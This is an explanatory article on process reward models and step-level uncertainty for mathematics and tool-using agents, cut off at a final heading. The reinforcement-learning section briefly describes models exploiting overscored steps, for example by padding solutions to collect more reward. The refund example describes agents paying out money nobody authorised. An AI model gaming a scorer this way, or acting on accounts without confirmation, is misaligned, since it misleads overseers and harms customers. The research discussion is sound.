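# Process reward models and uncertainty propagation, and whether their results on mathematics transfer to multi-tool agents

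## Scoring steps instead of answers: the background

A process reward model scores each step of an AI system's work, while an ordinary scoring model looks only at the finished result. Uncertainty propagation combines the uncertainty at each step into one estimate of whether the whole task will succeed. For language models, researchers developed both methods largely on mathematics and question answering, where a computer can check the final answer against a key. They now propose both for agents, which search the web, query databases and move money on someone's behalf. It is an open question how much of what they learned on mathematics carries over.

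A large language model produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on everything before it. When it solves a problem in writing, a mistake in an early line can therefore spoil all the later ones. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) gave this as a reason for building separate models to check solutions. An agent is a language model connected to other software. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the software carries it out, and the result is added to the text from which the model continues.

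### Two running examples

The first example is a small algebra problem. Three times a number, less 12, equals the number plus 6; what is the number? A model writes:

1. 3x − 12 = x + 6
2. 2x − 12 = 6
3. 2x = 18
4. x = 9

A faulty attempt has the same first two lines, then 2x = −6 and x = −3. The model subtracted 12 instead of adding it. Line 4 follows correctly from line 3, so the only new mistake is in line 3.

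The second example is a refund, modeled on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a shop's written rules. A customer writes that the lamp in order 1182 arrived broken and asks for the money back.

1. The agent looks up the order. The database returns a lamp at $40 and a kettle at $25, delivered nine days ago.
2. The agent looks up the refund policy. The policy allows refunds on damaged items within 30 days, once the customer has confirmed.
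3. The agent asks the customer to confirm a $40 refund to the original card. The customer agrees.
4. The agent calls the refund tool for $40. The tool returns a receipt.

In a faulty attempt the agent refunds the whole order, $65, at step 4.

A *step* is one unit of the model's work, which is a line of reasoning in mathematics and a message or tool call for an agent. The algebra and refund examples have four steps each. A *tool call* is a structured request to outside software, such as the request at step 4 of the refund example, which contains the order number, item and amount of 40. An *observation* is what a tool or user sends back, and the refund example has four. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps and observations in one attempt. It has four entries in the algebra example and eight in the refund example, not counting the customer's opening request.

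So half of the refund trajectory is text that the agent did not write. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its formal description of an agent. The model chooses its action based on the record so far and the latest observation, and the next observation comes from a separate source that the model does not control. The state of the database is also hidden, and the agent can see it only through tool calls. The algebra problem has no hidden state, since everything needed to judge line 3 is on the page.

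### Outcome rewards and process rewards

A *reward* is a score for how good a piece of work is, and a reward model is trained to predict that score. An *outcome reward model* scores only the finished attempt. Ideally it gives 1 to the solution that ends in x = 9 and 0 to the one that ends in x = −3. Cobbe and colleagues trained their checker this way. It read a problem and a solution and estimated the probability that the solution was correct, and its training labels depended only on the final answer.

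A *process reward model*, or PRM, scores each step given the task and the steps before it. For the faulty algebra, it might return scores of 0.97, 0.96, 0.06 and 0.05, which would place the error at line 3. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained such a model on model-written solutions whose lines people had marked as positive, negative or neutral.

Process and outcome rewards can conflict. Suppose a model writes 2x = 16 at line 3 and x = 9 at line 4. The two errors cancel, so an outcome check passes the solution. Similarly, a refund agent that skips step 3 and pays out $40 without asking leaves the database exactly as a careful agent would. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own test, which compares the final database with the correct one and so can pass a return that the customer never confirmed. A false pass does more harm in the refund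 case than in the algebra, because the flawed step is an unauthorised act on someone's account.

An agent's steps are also harder to label as correct or incorrect. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels: +1 for a step that advances the task, −1 for a wrong or harmful step, and 0 for a reasonable step that gains little, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead. An agent often has to try things to learn what its environment allows, so a scorer that marked every fruitless look-up as an error would penalize necessary exploration.

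### One probability behind both methods

What joins the two halves of the subject is a single quantity. Write hₜ for the history up to step t, meaning the task, the steps so far and any observations. The quantity is

pₜ = Pr(the task succeeds | hₜ).

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the process reward for mathematics as the probability of a correct final answer given the problem and the steps so far. For agents, *AgentPRM* (2025) defines the value of an action as the expected chance of future success after taking it, a standard definition in reinforcement learning (the training of models by reward).

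Uncertainty estimates may instead come from the probabilities a model assigned to its own words, the agreement among repeated answers, or the confidence the model states when asked. None of these is by definition a chance of success, so Oh and colleagues require that uncertainty over a whole trajectory be lower, on average, for runs that earn a higher reward. An estimate that meets this requirement carries information about pₜ and, after suitable rescaling, can be read as a guess at 1 − pₜ, the chance of failure. They also point out that some rules for combining step scores into a score for the whole attempt correspond directly to rules for combining step uncertainties.

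Both methods can be read as estimates of the same number, pₜ, but with some care. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one model to predict after every step whether the final answer would be right, and another to predict whether the steps so far were right. These predictions can easily differ. After the bad line 3 the steps so far are certainly wrong, yet a model that checks its result by substitution may correct the error and still finish with x = 9, so pₜ might be 0.3. A correct first line of a very hard problem may still leave pₜ at 0.1. Only the first type of scorer estimates pₜ directly, while the second does so to the extent that wrong steps lead to wrong answers and correct early steps usually lead to correct answers.

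The probability of success also depends on what produces the remaining steps. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines this probability relative to a particular language model, because a strong model may recover from a beginning that a weak one cannot. With an agent, the remaining steps also involve the customer and the tools. If the order database goes down after step 1, pₜ falls even though the agent did nothing wrong.

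Some researchers prefer to reward the change in this probability rather than its level. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) gives the example of two candidate steps from different partial solutions, where one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and the other raises it by 0.20. A scorer that uses only the level may still score the first step higher if its starting point was good enough. Estimates of pₜ also vary in reliability. Seven successes in ten trial continuations and 700 in a thousand both give an estimate of 0.7, but the second is much firmer evidence, so Li and colleagues have their model output a measure of reliability alongside the score.

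### What the number is for

The simplest use of a scorer is to choose among attempts. In *best-of-N*, a model generates N attempts and the system keeps the one the scorer ranks highest. If four attempts score 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, it keeps the first. A system can also score unfinished attempts, dropping the weak ones and extending the promising ones.

Step scores can also be used in training. If only the outcome is scored, all four lines of the faulty algebra receive a 0, including the two that were right. With step scores, the training procedure can discourage line 3 without discouraging lines 1 and 2. This should matter more in longer trajectories, where a single final score gives less information about any one step.

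The last use of a score is to decide when to stop or ask for help. An agent might hand the case to a person whenever its estimated chance of success falls below 0.8. Oh and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking agent that has to decide whether to complete a reservation or first ask about dates and budget. A low score on the $65 refund is useful mainly before the agent makes the call, so the scorer has to judge the proposed call without seeing the resulting observation.

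These uses require different properties in a score. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 70 of 100 cases given 0.7 should succeed. Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. A bin with average confidence 0.8 and a success rate of 0.6 has a gap of 0.2. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). A forecast of 0.7 for a task that succeeds has a squared difference of 0.09.

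*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, 2026). Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two correct examples score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

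A score can have a good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Dividing every score by a thousand leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the scores useless as probabilities; *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) warns of almost exactly this case. A scorer that returns the average success rate for every task has no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5. Best-of-N needs only the ranking, as Park and colleagues note, whereas a rule such as "ask a person below 0.8" needs scores that match actual success rates. Researchers usually compute AUROC over many tasks, so a scorer can earn a high value by telling easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing among several attempts at the same task.

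Park and colleagues also show how calibration affects the number of attempts made. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up. For C = 0.9, that means 4 attempts when p is 0.5 and 22 when p is 0.1. If a scorer gives 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1, sampling would stop after 4 attempts, with only about a 34% chance that any of them is right. The formula also assumes that failed attempts can be discarded without harm, which is true of algebra on scratch paper but not of refunds issued from a live account.

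### The benchmarks that recur

Much of the evidence comes from a few benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which contains 12,500 competition problems with worked solutions and final answers that a program can check.

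*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is an information-seeking dataset of about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions that typically require web browsing, file reading or other tools, each with one short answer.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard* (BFCL), by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), tests whether models write correct tool calls, including in multi-step tasks, and whether they can abstain from calling a tool. τ²-bench, by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), extends the test by Yao and colleagues. It covers customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), sets simulated household tasks, such as putting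 a washed apple in the fridge, which an agent can carry out through text commands.

### The transfer question

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists generalisation across domains and integration with agents' planning and memory among the field's unsolved problems. Fan and colleagues argue that transfer to agents may be difficult because a model can often go back and fix a mistake in mathematics, while a tool call may do something irreversible, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They add that agents also fail in ways that don't occur in a derivation, such as breaking a policy or accepting a customer's claim without checking it.

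Transfer can mean either running a scorer trained on mathematics, unchanged, on an agent's trajectories, or using the same method to train a new scorer on agent data. The second may work even if the first fails.

Five kinds of evidence help answer whether the mathematics results transfer to agents. Probability theory determines which ways of combining step-level uncertainty are valid, and under what assumptions, for any task. Experiments on mathematics measure how much step scores help under the most favourable conditions, and so how much benefit there is to transfer. Step-labelled test sets, in which someone has marked every step of an attempt or the first wrong one, exist for both mathematics and tool use, so scorers can be compared fairly directly across the two. Experiments with agents test the question most directly, though most use simulated shops and households. Records of agent failures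 show whether the mistakes are ones a step scorer could catch. The $65 refund is visible in the call, but if the policy tool had returned last year's rules, every step would look right.

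## How process reward models are trained and used

Training a process reward model requires many labeled steps. The labels can come from people, from trial continuations of the work, from a stronger model, or from the final outcome alone. Labels from these sources do not all measure the same thing, which affects how one can sensibly combine and use the scores.

### Human marking

The best-known hand-labelled dataset is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues built from model-written solutions to MATH problems. After filtering, it contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers knew the correct final answer but did not see a worked solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards one method. Under their instructions, a step was positive if it was reasonable, correct and easy to verify and also moved the solution forward, neutral if it met all these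 conditions except the last, and negative otherwise. For example, 3x − 12 = x + 6 is positive, and a line that only swaps its two sides is neutral.

For most of the collection, labellers stopped at the first negative step. In the faulty algebra, a labeller would mark lines 1 and 2 positive, mark line 3 negative and never judge line 4. This saves labour. It also makes the comparison with outcome labels cleaner, because both kinds of label show that a faulty solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only its location.

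Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that their current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the scorer must have misrated at least one step in each. As a result, only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the correct answer, though about 73% of the individual steps are right. The team retrained the scorer between rounds of labelling. In a smaller experiment, where a large scorer replaced the human labellers, they estimated that this way of choosing solutions made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

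### Rollout labels

Marking steps by hand is slow and needs people who can follow the mathematics. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) automated the marking. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they had a language model, the "completer", finish the solution from that point several times, and a program checked each final answer against the correct one. With eight continuations per step, they labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

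Suppose the completer starts from line 2 of the algebra problem and reaches x = 9 in 6 of 8 continuations. The *soft* label is the proportion, 6/8 = 0.75. The *hard* label is 1, because at least one continuation succeeded. With only eight continuations, the soft label is imprecise. Its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.41 to 0.93. Halving the standard error would take 32 continuations. Even at eight per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They estimate that collecting such labels takes about 39 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model.

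A rollout label estimates pₜ for this particular completer, not whether the step is valid. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call a model that predicts future success a value model. They argue that training a process reward model on rollout labels mixes this goal with the intended one of judging the current step.

Hard labels can therefore be wrong in either direction. If the completer repairs the faulty line 3 in 30% of its continuations, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, about 94%, and the wrong line is labeled correct. If it succeeds from a valid first line of a very hard problem only 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.9⁸, about 43%, and the valid line is labeled wrong.

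Researchers have tried several fixes. *Athena* (2025) keeps only the labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains on separate correctness and value labels for each step. Zhang and colleagues varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed for a step to be labelled correct. Results worsened as this threshold rose, so they recommend labelling a step correct if any continuation succeeds.

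### Judgement by a stronger model

A third way is to ask a capable language model to read the solution and mark the wrong steps. Like a human label, the resulting label concerns whether a step is valid, but it is limited by the model's ability to recognise errors, and the model will tend to miss errors it would make itself. Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 solutions this way, then kept only those where the model's labels and rollout labels placed the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data.

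The reliability of a judge's labels depends on what it has to decide. *PRO-Step* (2026) applied judge labels to a system that searches for documents before answering a question. The researchers labeled 50 trajectories themselves and agreed with the judge on 84% of the step labels. An audit with a frontier model measured agreement for each type of step using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the criterion was whether a passage contributed useful new information. The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but the order is what one would expect, since an answer can be checked against a fact, while the usefulness of a search or a thought is partly a matter of opinion.

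Formal proof software can mislabel a correct step if the step is translated incorrectly into formal language. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs mechanically, and labels the step incorrect if the Lean line fails. In one of its examples, the step relies on the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean line cites the library's theorem in a form the software does not accept. The step is therefore labeled incorrect although the mathematics is sound.

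### Implicit rewards from outcome labels

Yuan and colleagues found a way to get step scores without labelling any steps. They start with two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as a reference, and train the other. The score of a complete response y is

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained and the reference model assign to the text, and β is a scaling constant. Training raises this score for responses with a right final answer and lowers it for the rest. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the parts, each given what came before. The logarithm of the ratio therefore splits into a sum with one term per step, and each term serves as that step's reward.

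For example, if β is 1 and the trained model assigns the four lines of the faulty algebra 1.2, 1.1, 0.2 and 0.9 times the probability that the reference model does, the step rewards are the logarithms of these ratios: 0.18, 0.10, −1.61 and −0.11. The logistic function converts their sum, −1.44, into a 19% chance that the solution is right. Line 3 accounts for nearly all of the negative reward, although the training data had no label showing which line was wrong.

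The method also has a link to rollout labels. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of rewards up to step t satisfies

qₜ = β log E[ exp( r(y) / β ) ],

where E averages over the ways the reference model might continue from step t. This quantity lies between the average score of those continuations and the best score among them. With a large β it approaches the average, as a soft label does, and with a small β it approaches the maximum, like a hard label. Nobody has to generate the continuations.

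The equation holds for any two language models, whether or not they are well trained, because it follows from the fact that a model's probabilities sum to one. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the model's own score for the outcome, but only experiments can show whether that score tracks correctness.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method, PRIME, on this idea. PRIME's main attraction is that the scorer can learn from each new batch of solutions as soon as a program has checked their final answers. *FreePRM* (2025) provisionally labels the steps according to whether the outcome is correct. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* places it in the same family.

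Rollout labels and implicit rewards both need an outcome that a program can check, such as an algebra answer that can be compared with an answer key. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that complex agent tasks may have several valid outcomes whose quality depends on context. For those tasks, neither source of labels is available until someone has written a reliable check.

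### Training objectives

Most process reward models are classifiers. After each step, the model outputs a probability that the step is correct. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. If the model gives the faulty line 3 a 0.06 chance of being correct, the loss is −log 0.94, or about 0.06. If it gives 0.95, the loss is −log 0.05, or about 3. Lightman and colleagues had their model express each prediction as a single token, the unit of text that language models write, so one pass over a solution scores all its steps. They trained on three classes, but Wang and colleagues found little difference between three classes and two.

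With soft labels the task becomes regression to a number between 0 and 1. *SCOPE* (2025) and Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones. Predicting the average label minimises squared error, so a well-fitted regression model returns the completer's chance of success. A classifier trained on hard labels from eight continuations instead returns the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds. Where the completer's true chance is 0.3, a perfect fit to the hard labels would output 0.94. Such a model may rank steps well, but its output should not be treated as pₜ in a rule such as "ask a person below 0.8".

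A form of regression that takes less compute, which *FreePRM* attributes to a method called OVM, predicts the value of an unfinished solution using only the correctness of the final outcome. This is equivalent to labeling each step from a single continuation, the rest of the original attempt. The labels are very noisy, but producing them doesn't require generating extra text.

The third objective is pairwise preference, in which the model sees two candidate next steps and predicts which is better. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*, train scorers for tool calls this way, shuffling the two candidates so that the model cannot learn to favour a position. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues for comparing steps in mathematics too, because scoring each step separately makes the result depend heavily on precise labels, which are hard to obtain.

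Finally, a scorer can write a critique before giving its verdict, as ThinkPRM and GenPRM do. Such scorers are called "generative", but *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) also uses the word for models that write no critique and simply output a token meaning "no error", whose probability becomes the score. Li, Yao and colleagues train the critique-writing version of their tool scorer on reasoning passages from a larger model, each followed by the correct choice. A further version is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Writing a critique lets the model redo the arithmetic or reread a policy before it gives a verdict. However, it takes far more computation per step than reading off one probability, and two critiques of the same step may reach different verdicts.

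### Rewarding progress

All of these objectives can produce an estimate of how good the position is after a step. A progress reward measures how much the step changed that estimate. Suppose the chance of solving the algebra problem is 0.50 at the start and then 0.60, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.15 after the four lines. The progress rewards are +0.10, 0, −0.40 and −0.05. If the reward were the estimate itself, the third line would still receive 0.20 even though it ruined the solution. Progress rewards also add up to the overall change, here −0.35, regardless of the number of lines, so padding a solution with harmless lines doesn't increase the total reward.

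Yuan and colleagues define their step rewards as differences of this kind. *Rewarding Progress* recommends them for both search and reinforcement learning, and says a separate model, called the prover, should supply the success probabilities. In the extreme cases where a solver fails from every position or recovers from every mistake, no step changes its chance of success, so progress rewards based on its own probabilities would all be zero. A useful prover succeeds after some steps and fails after others. In a toy task of reproducing a hidden sequence, a mediocre model trained with a suitable prover reached full accuracy in 350 iterations. That experiment used exact success probabilities, but a real system would have to estimate them. If two estimates each have a standard error of 0.15 and their errors are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 0.21, which is larger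 than most of the changes in the example.

### From step scores to one score

To compare complete attempts, a system has to reduce each attempt's step scores to one number, and the rule it uses affects the comparison. The table applies four rules to two attempts, one with a single doubtful step and one whose steps are all fairly good.

| Rule | 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
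| Product | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The product and the minimum favour the second attempt, while the average and the last step favour the first.

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. This is exact if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier steps were. If each score instead describes its step in isolation, multiplying them assumes that errors occur independently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which calibrated step scores do not produce a calibrated score for the trajectory. The product also penalises length, so twenty steps scored 0.97 each get a lower total score (0.54) than four steps scored 0.90 each (0.66).

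Taking the minimum of the step scores, as Wang and colleagues do, assumes that an attempt is as good as its weakest step. The probability that all steps are correct cannot exceed the probability that any one of them is correct, so the minimum is an upper limit on the probability that the whole attempt is correct, whether or not the steps are independent. But the minimum ignores the number of weak steps, so an attempt with three steps at 0.40 gets the same score as an attempt with one.

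Averaging the step scores estimates the share of steps that are correct. This suits tasks where a good step can make up for a bad one, but not derivations, where the scores of many routine lines will hide a fatal error in the average. Using only the last score assumes that it already accounts for every earlier step.

The right assumption depends on where the labels came from. If 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90 are probabilities that each step is valid, the attempt probably contains an error at step 3. If they are estimates of future success, the solver got into trouble at step 3 and then recovered, and the current estimate is 0.90. Multiplying the scores would then penalize the attempt for a problem the solver has already overcome. Zhang and colleagues make this argument, and their results support it. The last score worked best for models trained on rollout labels, while the product or minimum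 worked better for models trained on human or judge labels. They also acknowledge that using only the last score has a drawback, because at the end of a solution that score predicts only whether the answer is right, so the system is back to scoring outcomes.

When the reward model was trained on human labels, it made little difference whether a solution's score was the product or the minimum of its step scores. In the main experiment by Lightman and colleagues, which selected from 1,860 solutions per problem, the product gave 78.2% correct answers and the minimum 77.6%. Treating neutral steps as negative put the minimum slightly ahead, at 77.8% against 77.4%.

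### Ranking, search and reinforcement learning

The first use of a process reward model is to rank finished attempts, by best-of-N or by a weighted vote. In the vote, which Wang and colleagues also tested, the system adds the scores of all attempts that share a final answer. If two attempts reach x = 9 with scores of 0.50 and 0.45 and one reaches x = −3 with 0.70, best-of-N returns −3 because that attempt has the highest score, while the vote returns 9 because its scores total 0.95. Voting works only when a program can tell that two attempts reached the same result, which is easy for numbers but harder for a conversation with a customer.

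The second use is to steer a search while the attempts are still in progress. In a *beam search*, the system might hold four partial solutions, extend each in two ways, score the eight results and keep the best four. It repeats this until the solutions are complete. Dropping weak partial solutions early reduces the computation spent on finishing them.

Search requires more from a scorer than ranking does, because a step can be valid and still lead nowhere, and a scorer that checks only validity will miss this. Lightman and colleagues saw this problem in an early phase of their labelling. Labellers rated several candidate next steps, and the solution continued from a random positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made frustratingly slow progress. An estimate of future success is more useful for search, even though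 it measures a step's correctness less faithfully.

The third use is reinforcement learning, where the scores serve as rewards for training the model itself. Wang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far a model shifts in each update, and gave a reward at the end of every step instead of only at the end of the solution. PRIME combines step rewards with outcome rewards. It calculates the outcome part by comparing each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same problem. If one of four attempts succeeds, it receives 1 − 0 = 1 and each failure receives 0 − 1/3, or about −0.33. The implicit step rewards then adjust the credit within each attempt.

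Training pushes a model towards whatever the scorer rewards, including steps it scores too highly by mistake. The usual method adds up the rewards from the current step onwards. If every line that looks correct earns 0.97, a solution padded to twenty lines earns 19.4 in total, while a concise four-line solution earns 3.88. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that summing imperfect step rewards magnifies their errors and lets the model exploit steps whose scores are too high. It describes one response, a method called PURE, which transforms the step rewards before using them.

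The scorer's training data also goes out of date as the model changes, which Cui and colleagues regard as the main obstacle. The model can learn to exploit a fixed scorer, and collecting new step labels in every round is too expensive, so PRIME keeps updating its scorer from outcomes. When they wrote in 2025, leading models still relied mainly on outcome rewards that a program could check. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning out of their study, so their results only cover ranking.

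### When the step is a tool call

To judge the refund call, a scorer needs information about what the tools do and what they have returned. Each case in the data of Li, Yao and colleagues therefore includes the user's request, the earlier calls with their observations, and the descriptions of the available tools. The scorer needs the order record from step 1 to determine that $40 is right and $65 is wrong, and the tool description to determine whether the call refunds one item or the whole order.

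A tool step can be scored before or after the tool runs. *SCI-PRM* (2026), a scorer for scientific reasoning with tools, pauses at each tool step while building its training data and runs the tool. A search returns its top five results, and code returns its output and any error messages. The completer then continues, and a judge model checks the choice of tool, the arguments and how the results are used. Waiting for the result makes the label better informed and does no harm when the tool is a search, but a score given after the tool runs is too late to stop a harmful action such as a bad refund.

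Progress rewards need similar care with tools, because the chance of success can change both when the agent chooses a call and when the observation arrives. In mathematics, a step and its result are the same piece of text. Suppose an agent sensibly decides to look up an order, but the database is down. The chance of success might stay at 0.8 after the choice and fall to 0.3 after the error message. A reward computed across both points would penalize the agent for the outage, even though only the change at the first point reflects the quality of its decision.

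Rollout labels also become harder to produce. To continue eight times from step 3 of the refund, the system must restore the database and the simulated customer to the same state each time. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) concludes that the effect of a single step is well defined in theory but could not be measured in practice with a feasible amount of replaying. Some checks need no learning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests each operation against its declared input and output types. Such a check would reject a refund whose amount was the word "forty", but it would accept $65 whether or not that was the correct amount.

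In theory, implicit rewards work better with tools. A tool responds to a given call in the same way whichever model made it, so the probability of the observation cancels out of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and the sum over the agent's own steps still means the same thing. Training still needs a reliable check of the outcome.

Step labels need to account for exploration. Fan and colleagues use 0 for reasonable steps that achieve little, and whoever uses the labels must then decide whether a 0 counts as good or bad. If it counts as good, an agent can run harmless look-ups indefinitely without losing any score, but if it counts as bad, the agent learns not to look things up. Mathematics has a mild version of this problem because, as Cui and colleagues observe, an incorrect step can help by ruling out an approach.

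Fan and colleagues also continue labelling after the first error, whereas the PRM800K labellers mostly stopped there. Every later step that depends on the mistake gets −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to an independent subtask. Suppose the agent misreads the price of the lamp as $45, asks the customer to confirm $45 and then refunds it. All three steps get −1, although the last two follow correctly from the first. If the agent then answers an unrelated question about delivery, that step can get +1. An agent's trajectory often contains several independent subtasks, and stopping at the first error would leave the later ones unlabelled.

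The last choice is between absolute and pairwise scoring. A pairwise scorer suits an agent that drafts several calls and needs to pick one. If the correct refund is $40 and the agent drafts calls for $40 and $65, the scorer only has to rank the $40 call higher. But if the customer has not yet confirmed, both calls break the policy, and the scorer cannot reject both. It also produces no probability that a system could compare with a threshold or combine over a trajectory. An absolute scorer can reject every call and produce such a probability, provided its labels mean the same thing for a database query, a question to the customer and a payment.

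## How uncertainty is carried from step to step, and what probability theory allows

A process reward model learns its step scores from labels. Uncertainty methods usually get theirs from the language model doing the task, so they can start without labels. They then combine the step scores into an estimate for the whole trajectory. Probability theory limits what we can infer from any such combination, whether the task is solving an algebra problem or processing a refund. But the assumptions that make the scores easy to combine suit algebra much better than tasks like refunds.

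### Where a step's uncertainty score comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. The average negative logarithm of these probabilities is one measure of a step's uncertainty. If the four tokens of a short step had probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.50, the average would be 0.27. About two-thirds of that would come from the last token, which might be the amount of a refund. Averaging over tokens keeps a long step from looking uncertain merely because it is long.

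Another method is to generate the same step several times and see whether the versions agree. If seven of ten drafts refund $40 and three refund $65, the entropy, a standard measure of spread, is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or about 0.61. Ten identical drafts would give 0. For written answers, researchers first group the drafts by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. Lin and colleagues point out that grouping is harder for actions, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. Refund calls for $40 and $65 differ by only two characters but pay out different amounts, while looking up an order by its number or by the customer's email may return the same record.

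The cheapest method is to ask the model how confident it is.

Oh and colleagues compare the three signals and find that each has a weakness that gets worse in agents. Token probabilities require no extra computation and have a clear mathematical basis, but they are unavailable for many leading models, and averages over long free-form text are less informative. Repeated sampling works with any model but requires a great deal of computation over a long run. Stated confidence is available for every model and takes almost no extra computation, but it lacks a theoretical basis and tends to become inflated as noisy observations accumulate in the agent's record.

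None of the three shows that a step is right. For example, an agent that has misread the refund policy may draft the $65 call in ten out of ten attempts.

### The uncertainty of a whole trajectory

Oh and colleagues write the uncertainty of a trajectory with T turns as

U(trajectory) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [ U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ) ],

where the sum runs over turns 1 to T. Aᵢ is the agent's action at turn i and Oᵢ the observation that follows. Eᵢ is the state of the environment, which includes the record of the conversation and the database behind the tools. E₀ and O₀ are the task specification and the user's opening request. U can be entropy or a negative log probability. As with implicit rewards, taking the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, here with a term for each action and each observation. The environment state has no term of its own because Oh and colleagues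 assume that it updates by a fixed rule.

In the refund example, the database look-ups contribute almost nothing to the observation terms, because the same query returns the same record. The customer's reply at step 3 adds about 0.50 if 80% of customers would confirm the refund and 20% would change their minds.

Without tools or users, there are no observation terms, and the formula reduces to U(O₀) + Σᵢ U(Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁, O₀), the uncertainty of the question plus that of each line the model writes. Most methods for written reasoning also drop U(O₀) because they assume the question is clear. Oh and colleagues show that several familiar scores are lower bounds on the remaining sum, because neither its largest term nor a weighted average of its terms can exceed it. They match the sum with the product rule for reward scores, and the largest term with the minimum rule.

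Lin and colleagues explain why scoring an agent in the same way, by adding up the action terms and ignoring the observations, does not give the entropy of its actions. Each action term takes the earlier observations as known, but the total does not account for how those observations might have differed. The missing observation terms are hard to supply, because nobody can read a customer's token probabilities. In their pilot tests, Oh and colleagues averaged only the action terms.

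If U is a negative log probability, the sum in the complete formula measures how unlikely this exact trajectory was, but an unlikely trajectory can still be a good one. A customer who changes her mind and asks for a replacement lamp makes the conversation less predictable, but the agent may serve her just as well. Lin and colleagues conclude that adding up step entropies is well defined but doesn't estimate the chance of success. Estimating that chance requires either checking the totals against known outcomes or starting with step scores that are already probabilities of being correct.

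### Multiplying step confidences

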